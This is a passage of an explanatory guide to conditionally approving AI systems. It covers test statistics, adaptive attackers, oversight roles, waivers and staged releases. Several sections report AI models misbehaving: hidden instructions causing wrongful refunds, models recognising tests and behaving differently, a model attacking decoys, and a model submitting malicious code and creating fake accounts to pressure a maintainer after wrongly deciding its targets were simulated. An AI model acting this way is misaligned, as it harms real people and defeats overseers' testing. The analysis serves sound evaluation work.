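In the invented refund agent's first test, six of 200 hidden instructions produced a wrongful refund, a failure rate of 3%. Suppose the makers then add the classifier, the red-teamers write 200 new notes, and none of the notes produces a wrongful refund. The failure rate has probably fallen, but 200 clean trials can't show that it is zero.

### The rule of three

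Call the true failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The approver wants to know how high *p* could be before a clean run became implausible. Statisticians usually draw that line at a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

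*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 200 clean notes the limit is 1.5%. (The 95% is not the chance that the agent is safe. It means that an agent with a failure rate above 1.5% would have a clean run less than 5% of the time.)

That is weak evidence about an agent that started at 3%. If the repair had only cut the rate to 1%, the agent would still pass a test of 200 notes 13% of the time, because 0.99²⁰⁰ is 0.13. With as many attacks as before, it would make more than three wrongful refunds a day, costing about $61,000 a year even with the $50 limit.

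The approver should therefore decide what failure rate is tolerable, then calculate the number of trials from it. The agent has 10,000 ordinary conversations a day, and the table shows this calculation for faults in them.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

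A fault that strikes once in 50,000 conversations would take 150,000 clean trials to rule out, or 15 days of the agent's full traffic.

A test that allows some failures needs more trials to rule out the same failure rate. With one failure allowed, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. The classifier condition allows two wrongful refunds in 1,000 attacks, which is a rate of 0.2%, but a pass rules out only failure rates above 0.63%. To rule out rates above 0.2%, the approver could require 1,500 trials with no failures or 3,150 with at most two. The longer test is less likely to reject a good system. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05% would pass the shorter test 47% of the time and the longer one 79% of the time.

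By this standard, the refund agent's other conditions seem to require too little testing. A fraud analyst who finds all 20 planted refunds might still miss one in seven. The stop switch has to pass only three tests, which is too few for the rule of three, and the exact formula rules out only failure rates above 63%. Three tests are defensible for the switch, though the classifier needs many more, because the switch, like the refund limit, is ordinary software that engineers can also inspect.

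### Testing again after a failure

An agent with a true failure rate of 1.5% has about a 5% chance of handling 200 notes without a failure. If its makers change nothing and run the test ten times, with new notes each time, the chance of at least one run without failures is about 40%. If they show the approver only that run, the rule of three no longer applies, because it assumes a single test. The approver should ask for every trial of that version, because the full record would typically show about 30 failures in 2,000 trials.

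Stopping a test early can bias the result if the tester stops as soon as the results are good enough to pass, because that favours lucky runs. AISI offers a free tool, optstop, that instead ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough.

Makers usually change something after a failure, but the change may stop only the notes they have already seen. The classifier condition therefore requires new notes in each retest.

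Developers of frontier models take similar precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data, and that OpenAI built several tests of the model's conduct only after training. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of 544 simple questions, makes 112 of them public and keeps the rest private.

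Even with fresh notes, a bad version can pass by luck. If the makers submit ten bad versions in a row, each may have a 5% chance of passing. The approver can allow for this by making each retest harder. The first test could accept a 2.5% chance of passing a bad version, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time, which keeps the chance that any bad version passes below 5%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% would then take about 370 clean trials on the first test, 440 on the second, and 70 more on each later test than on the one before.

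### When the trials mislead

The rule of three applies only to the kind of case tested. If the red-teamers write 3,000 notes in English and none works, they have ruled out a failure rate of 0.1% for English notes. If one real attack in twenty is in Portuguese and the classifier misses all of those, the true failure rate is at least 5%. Tests can also be harsher than real use, as OpenAI's deliberately difficult ones are. To measure faults in ordinary conversations, testers should therefore use a random sample of recent real conversations.

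The trials must also be independent. Three hundred notes could easily be thirty rewordings of each of ten ideas, and if the classifier catches one wording, it will probably catch the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. With groups of thirty and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 notes count as about 19 independent ones, and the lowest failure rate the test can rule out rises from 1% to about 15%.

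The correlation can be much lower. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four close variants and found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within a group for the twelve best models. At 0.20, 300 questions give about as much information as 190 independent ones. Attack notes may be more strongly correlated than that, since a jailbreak that works on one request often works on many.

### Right once or right every time

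A single average also doesn't show whether failures are spread across many cases or concentrated in a few. Kelly and colleagues measured this by asking 18 models each question six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. An approver who compared the two models on single answers would greatly underestimate the difference in reliability.

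If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Testers can reproduce and repair these failures more easily. Until they do, a customer who runs into one won't get a correct answer by asking again, and an attacker can use it repeatedly.

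These figures are not everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People working without tools also got 9% of the original questions wrong. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so the result matters less for an agent that reads order notes than for one that judges photographs of damaged goods. The hypothetical retailer's testers could still easily use the same measure, by submitting each case four times and counting it as passed only if the agent gets it right every time.

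### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test of 1,000 attacks gives little direct evidence about the worst of the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from such a test. A model's answers vary, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the hundredth try. The researchers therefore measured each attack's chance of success instead of recording one pass or fail, and looked at how the highest chances rose as the number of attacks grew.

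The highest chance rises in a regular pattern. Each tenfold increase in the number of attacks shrinks its logarithm towards zero by about the same proportion. The table applies this pattern to invented measurements for the refund agent.

| Number of different attacks | Typical success rate of the best one | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) | −3 |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) | −2 |
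| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | −1.33 |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) | −0.89 |

If 4,000 people a day each tried a new attack, the retailer would face 100,000 attacks in 25 days. By then, it should expect somebody to have found a note that works about one time in eight, although the best note in the test worked one time in a hundred.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using older Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast how often the worst of 90,000 would succeed, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true rate. That is accurate enough to warn of a coming problem but too rough for a pass mark, because a forecast of 13% could mean an attack that works 1.3% of the time or one that nearly always works. Across all their forecasts of the worst request, the method's forecasts were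 too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

The forecast depends on the ten most successful attacks in the test, so a few unusual ones can distort it. It also requires either many runs of each attack or access to the model's internal probabilities, which a retailer that rents a model may not have. The researchers assumed that the attacks the model faces in use would be of the same kind as those in the test, and they did not study attackers who change their methods in response to the model.

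### Opponents who adapt

Real attackers change their methods and can keep trying. In one of OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the instructions hidden in outside material. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 330 attempts. On a separate set of attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A condition for a system that faces determined attackers should therefore specify how many attempts each attacker gets.

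An opponent who waits is harder to catch through testing. A fraudster might discover a note that fools the refund agent during its pilot and save it until after the full launch. The testers would see no fraud because none would have happened yet. Some carmakers did something similar with engines that ran cleanly in emissions tests but polluted on the road.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a limit on how much a better test can help against an opponent who tampers with the system. In the proof, the opponent can make the system look exactly like an untouched one until it is approved, can tell when that happens, and keeps access afterwards. The test result may be accurate for the period of the test, but if the approval is permanent and nobody checks the system again, the expected number of extra failures grows in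 proportion to how long the system runs. A longer, stricter or secretly randomised test can't lower that number unless it also approves fewer sound systems.

The proof also relies on assumptions that the retailer can remove, either by cutting off the opponent's access or by continuing to check and making the approval revocable. Singh analyses a monitor that counts failures after approval and permanently stops the system when there are too many. The possible number of failures above an agreed rate then grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred times as many tasks allow about ten times as many extra failures. In simulated banking work, the monitor reduced security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker knew how it worked. Part of that drop came from stopping the agent, which attempted only about half the tasks.

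### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently during a test even without an outside attacker. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, the safety lab Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra had detected that it was being tested. Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an agent in a closed test environment that identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

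A clean result is weaker evidence if the system recognises even some of the tests as tests. Suppose the refund agent recognises 41% of its test notes and always behaves well on those. Then only 177 of 300 clean trials provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they rule out only failure rates above 1.7%, instead of above 1%. If it recognises every test, the clean trials provide no evidence about how it behaves in production.

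Testers may not know which figure to use, because they usually judge whether a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down incriminating information.

A good result on one test may also fail to carry over to another. OpenAI planted decoy targets around some very hard hacking exercises to see whether its models would cheat by attacking them. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result "does not establish" that GPT-6 Astra would respect every limit in real use, since the test covered only two planted services. Later the same month, AISI reported that in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain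 attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results can be right. But an approver who had seen only OpenAI's result would have thought GPT-6 Astra less prone to unauthorised attacks than AISI's result suggests.

A model can also wrongly decide that real people are part of a test. In a July 2026 test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake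 accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulated copies. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

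Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in its own simulation. Both did harm substantially less often than Mythos 5, and they did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far this result applies to the real world, because the models were right that they were in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test.

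An approver should therefore treat failed and passed tests differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. If the refund agent pays a wrongful refund and its reasoning includes "this is only a test", it has still failed, because it could make the same mistake with a real customer.

After a model passes a test, the approver should ask in how many trials it appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and whether it behaved worse in the others. Replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognise, and monitoring in production covers some of what the test missed. The payment system applies the $50 refund limit whether or not the model thinks it is being tested, so the limit avoids this problem.

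## Who checks, who decides and who may waive a condition

The invented refund agent may open to all customers only if no more than two of 1,000 hidden instructions cause a wrongful refund. Suppose the product manager runs this test himself, a week before the launch date, and four of the instructions cause wrongful refunds. He excludes two as unrealistic, one because it is in a dialect that he thinks no customer uses, and the other because it is six pages long, unlike any real order note. That leaves two, so the agent passes.

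He may be honest, and either objection could be right. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.4%, twice the pass mark, has about a 24% chance of passing this test if every failure counts, and about a 63% chance if somebody can explain away two failures.

### Four roles

Conditional approval involves four jobs. At the hypothetical retailer, the product team builds the classifier. The fraud team attacks it and reports every result. The operations director accepts the residual risk, which is about $12,000 a year in wrongful refunds if the classifier just meets the pass mark. An engineer controls how many customers reach the agent, and can delay the full launch by limiting the agent to 500 conversations a day until the fraud team's report arrives.

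Different combinations of roles cause different problems. Builders who test their own work tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it. A tester who also accepts the risk can adjust the result to suit the decision, as the product manager did. If the person who accepts the risk also controls the launch, nobody else has to see the report before the agent goes live. Separate testers don't help much if decision-makers can ignore them, as OpenAI did with the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o.

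A company with five employees can't give every role to a different person. It should at least make sure that whoever runs the test has no launch date to meet, and that whoever accepts the risk gets the full results. The person accepting the risk may well want the launch, because somebody has to weigh the disadvantages of delay.

Launch pressure also affects whole companies. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes all frontier companies to underinvest in safety because falling behind harms them too much.

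### Choosing a tester

| Who tests | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builders (self-certification) | Everything | None | Know the system best, but share its blind spots | Staff time |
| A second team inside the company | Nearly everything | Some, if it reports to a different manager | Good, if the company can staff it | Staff time and a short delay |
| A paid outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | More, but it may want to be hired again | Often specialised in one kind of risk | Fees, security work and a longer delay |
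| A government tester | Whatever the company agrees to or the law requires | Takes no fee, but may need the company's cooperation | High at the best institutes, in a few fields | Public money and the company's staff time |

A second team inside the company is enough to check a $50 refund limit. The more a failure could hurt outsiders, the stronger the case for a tester who doesn't work for the company.

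Internal teams can miss incidents even when they search hard for them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, METR, so involving METR had helped before it read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

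Another fault lasted longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap led Anthropic to raise its past estimate of one chemical and biological risk.

Outside testers can also do harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on during the test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. Anthropic says this was AISI's standard practice at the time and no longer is. All four of Anthropic's own incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built, where a wrong setting connected the model to the open internet. A company that hires testers should therefore agree with them beforehand on who watches the test and who can stop it.

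### What outside testers may see

A company that lets outsiders examine its model risks losing its most valuable property. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to make that risk manageable in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all.

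A tester can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the tester can only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it uses to choose its next word. White-box access includes the model's parameters, its training data and the records of its development. For the refund agent, a black-box tester would submit order notes and count refunds, while a white-box tester could also read the classifier's settings and see that the classifier skips notes from the call centre.

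Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks. Somebody could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities elsewhere, tamper with it or get past its safeguards. Testers could also expose material by accident, let an attacker obtain their login details, or keep their access after the work ends. The report rates how severe each risk is for six types of access, from sending simple queries to accessing the computers that run the model. It then assigns protective measures to the developer, the tester or both. The measures follow familiar computer security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a set date.

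This approach is more useful than arguing over whether outsiders should have "full access". A team testing for jailbreaks may need a way to switch off account bans, as AISI did at OpenAI, but have no use for the training data. The severity ratings are experts' judgements rather than measurements. The report covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. Google supported the project, and staff from AI companies took part in the workshops. These staff understand the security risks well but have an interest in limiting what outsiders see.

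### METR's review of Anthropic

METR is a research non-profit in California that studies how capable and how dangerous AI models are. It has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models several times, with different levels of access.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report internally. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, the internal review, written answers and interviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but found parts of the argument weak.

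Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic supports this rating with eight claims, arguing among other things that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment. If a model were misaligned throughout, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is weak evidence because Claude is the model whose alignment is in question.

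*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's opinion of that section. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training (training meant to make models behave as intended). That reason gets weaker with each more capable model, so an approval that depends on it should end when the next model arrives, even if every safeguard is unchanged.

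Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If a dangerous model could have received much the same report, the "low" rating is not strong evidence of safety.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the reviewers are right, people who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

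Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor wording changes and improved some of its methodology, but changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the criticisms.

### More access, less published evidence

By the time that review appeared, Anthropic had changed the terms for later reviews. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes an October 15 announcement. Anthropic had begun giving six people from METR nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and a place to work. It also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

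With more access, METR reviewed a different part of the August report, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of the previous report, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. This time, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

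The public could check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

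Redaction was less of a problem in a pilot earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it points out.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. Published evidence would let competitors copy methods that work, let scientists outside the industry take part, and help people tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make some redactions necessary.

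Others doubt that METR can act as a check at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR gives METR someone who knows the company from the inside, but it also adds to those ties.

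METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator. METR can test and publish, but it can't stop a release. So an approver who relies on an outside evaluator must still give someone else the power to stop a release, unless a law does.

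### Waivers in the US government

A waiver is a recorded decision to release a system even though it does not meet a condition. Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets detailed rules for waivers at US federal agencies. The memorandum was still in force in May 2026.

Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the text of that memorandum, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone gets housing or credit. Agencies must:

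- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact
- monitor it in use
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people a way to appeal, where appropriate
- invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

The impact assessment separates two of the four roles. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must look for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must then sign the assessment.

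Only the agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials, can waive a practice, and the officer can't delegate the decision. The officer must assess the particular system and, based on that assessment, explain in writing why following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and evidence, and publish a summary. The officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid and can revoke it at any time.

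These rules are strict, but they have gaps. When the officer waives a practice, the rules don't require another protection in its place. The same officer is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI. Pilots don't need a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them, although agencies must still follow the practices where practicable.

### After the April 2026 deadline

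Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives some of the results.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use had all the required practices |
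| Veterans Affairs | Completed the entries for 90 uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact |
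| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Had posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

The rule had some effect, since Veterans Affairs took four systems out of use. But some of the most sensitive uses were in agencies that had reported nothing new. Homeland Security uses the Mobile Fortify app to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, though it had known about the deadline for a year.

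Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop describes only one in use, at the Energy Department, which waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classified that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

The low number of waivers doesn't mean that agencies met the requirements, because an agency can also remove a use from the high-impact category. Anyone who counts waivers should therefore count these reclassifications too. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department together removed three uses, which freed those uses from every minimum practice. The changes may have been correct, as two of the three uses were general office assistants from Microsoft. But when the memorandum presumes a use to be high-impact, an official can reclassify it by documenting the change for the chief AI officer. The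 agency must normally publish a summary of the decision and its justification, but it has to send the decision to OMB only if OMB asks.

### What a sound waiver contains

Suppose the invented retailer's classifier lets ten of 1,000 hidden instructions through, when the condition allows two. It is late November, and engineers need six weeks to improve the classifier. The operations director could grant this waiver:

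> Release 2.0 failed the test on hidden instructions, making ten wrongful refunds when the limit is two. It may still open to all customers on December 1, because without it about 2,000 customers a day would wait more than a week for an answer. Until the classifier passes, the payment system will hold any refund that takes an order's total above $10. The head of payments audit must confirm the $10 limit before December 1. This waiver ends on January 15, when the agent returns to its pilot unless it has passed the full test. The head of customer service owns the waiver and will report losses to the operations director every week.

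The reason given for the waiver explains why waiting would be worse than releasing the agent with this fault. "We need to launch by Christmas" wouldn't explain that, because it only repeats the request.

The substitute protection addresses the same risk as the missed condition. Attacks now succeed five times as often as the condition allows, but each can take only a fifth as much, so the expected loss is still about $33 a day if the number of attacks doesn't change. Launching early means staff will have to approve more refunds. Extra training for the customer service team would not prevent any wrongful refunds, though it would be easier to promise.

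As with a good deferred condition, missing the deadline has an automatic consequence. The federal rule's yearly review, by contrast, depends on someone being willing to end an arrangement everyone has got used to. The waiver names an owner, who has to get the fault repaired, and a different person grants the waiver. If the head of customer service could extend it alone, the January deadline would have little effect.

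Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that waivers could indicate how well agencies are managing risk. A company can learn the same from its own waivers if it records every request, including those it refuses. If it has refused none in a year, approval has probably become a formality. Other bad signs are waivers granted in the last days before a launch, reasons copied from one form to the next, and second or third extensions.

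If five products in a row need a waiver from the same requirement and none of them causes harm, the approver should rewrite or drop the requirement. But the approver should stop waiving tests that keep predicting real losses.

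## Releasing in stages and keeping the approval valid

Approvers often grant waivers because they see only two choices, holding a system back or opening it to everybody. A staged release gives them other options by starting with a few users and requiring a new conditional approval for each later group. For every stage, the approver should write down who gets access, what to measure, and which results would lead them to widen or reverse the release. If the approver doesn't specify those results, access will widen on the planned date whatever happens, and the stage will only slow the launch.

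The first users may be the company's own staff, volunteers or customers it has vetted, as with Anthropic's trusted access to Claude Mythos 5. These people report problems quickly, but they can differ from the public in important ways. For example, few fraudsters would volunteer to test a refund system. A random sample of ordinary customers gives better evidence of how a full launch would go. *Statement 35* suggests splitting traffic between the current version and the new one, which also gives the makers a comparison. If complaints rise equally in both groups, the cause is probably something other than the new version, such as late deliveries.

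### One stage for the refund agent

Suppose the invented retailer's agent has finished its pilot of 500 conversations a day, and its classifier has passed the test with 1,000 hidden instructions. The approver could still add a stage before the full launch:

> For 30 days, the agent will handle 2,000 randomly chosen conversations a day. Every morning the fraud analyst will add any wrongful refunds to a running total. If the total is six or fewer after 30 days, the agent may serve all customers. If it is seven to nine, the stage will run for another 30 days with a new count. If it reaches ten, the duty manager will return the agent to its pilot that day.

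The stage covers 60,000 conversations. If attacks are as common as before, a classifier that only just meets its pass mark would let through about four wrongful refunds during the stage. An agent with that classifier has an 89% chance of going straight to the full launch and less than a 1% chance of going back to the pilot. If the classifier is useless against real attackers, the agent will make about two wrongful refunds a day and reach ten in five days. With the $50 limit in place, those ten refunds would cost the retailer at most $500. After a full launch, the same fault could cost $500 every day.

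A total of six also rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate of more than about two wrongful refunds a day at full traffic.

The approver has to set these numbers before the stage starts, or a product manager may explain away the seventh wrongful refund on day 29. The stage might also miss the Christmas rush, or a fraudster who waits for the full launch, so the refund limit and the daily check should stay in place after it ends.

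### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves driverless cars in steps. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver ready to take over, then with nobody at the wheel, and only then applies to deploy them. The current rules require 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

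California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, lists what else the company must supply before deployment. The company must describe a safety case that covers the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations, among other things. It must also report the past year's collisions, hard braking and occasions when a car got stuck, and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside the roads and conditions it designed them for. The DMV may ask outside experts about the safety case, and it approves the application only if satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. But much of the evidence consists of the company's own statements, including a certification that it is satisfied, based on its tests, that the cars are safe.

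A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In August, CPUC (2026) approved a filing from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, six and a half months after Waymo first submitted it.

The permits also limit where the cars may go. Until November 2025, Waymo could operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and in an area mostly within Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The DMV then widened the area, but Waymo's planned service in San Diego still depended on the CPUC.

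Few companies get through all the steps. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, six that had received permits to test without one, and three that had received permits to deploy driverless vehicles.

### Cruise goes back two steps

According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), a vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian on October 2, 2023, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, which is the first stage of the permit process.

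The crash was only part of the reason for Cruise's suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED (2023) reported that the company had not disclosed the full details of the collision. Such concealment undermines any staged release, because the approver relies largely on the company's own reports to decide whether to widen or reverse a stage. In a staged release of the refund agent, a hidden failure could be a reason to stop, even if the failure itself was small.

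Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can also impose restrictions short of suspension, limiting the size of a company's fleet, where it drives, how fast, and in what weather. If the danger is immediate, it can do so without notice. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until then. If the product team disputes the tenth wrongful refund, the retailer should likewise return the agent to the pilot while the team argues its case.

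### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By the following June it had reported at least 13 cases of its cars driving into freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety agency, reports that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and drove in at speed.

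Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, recalled the cars and changed the software. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that the company then returned to freeways in stages, starting in Phoenix on July 29, with Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area to follow. Phoenix was a sensible place to start because cars there had made nearly half of the known errors.

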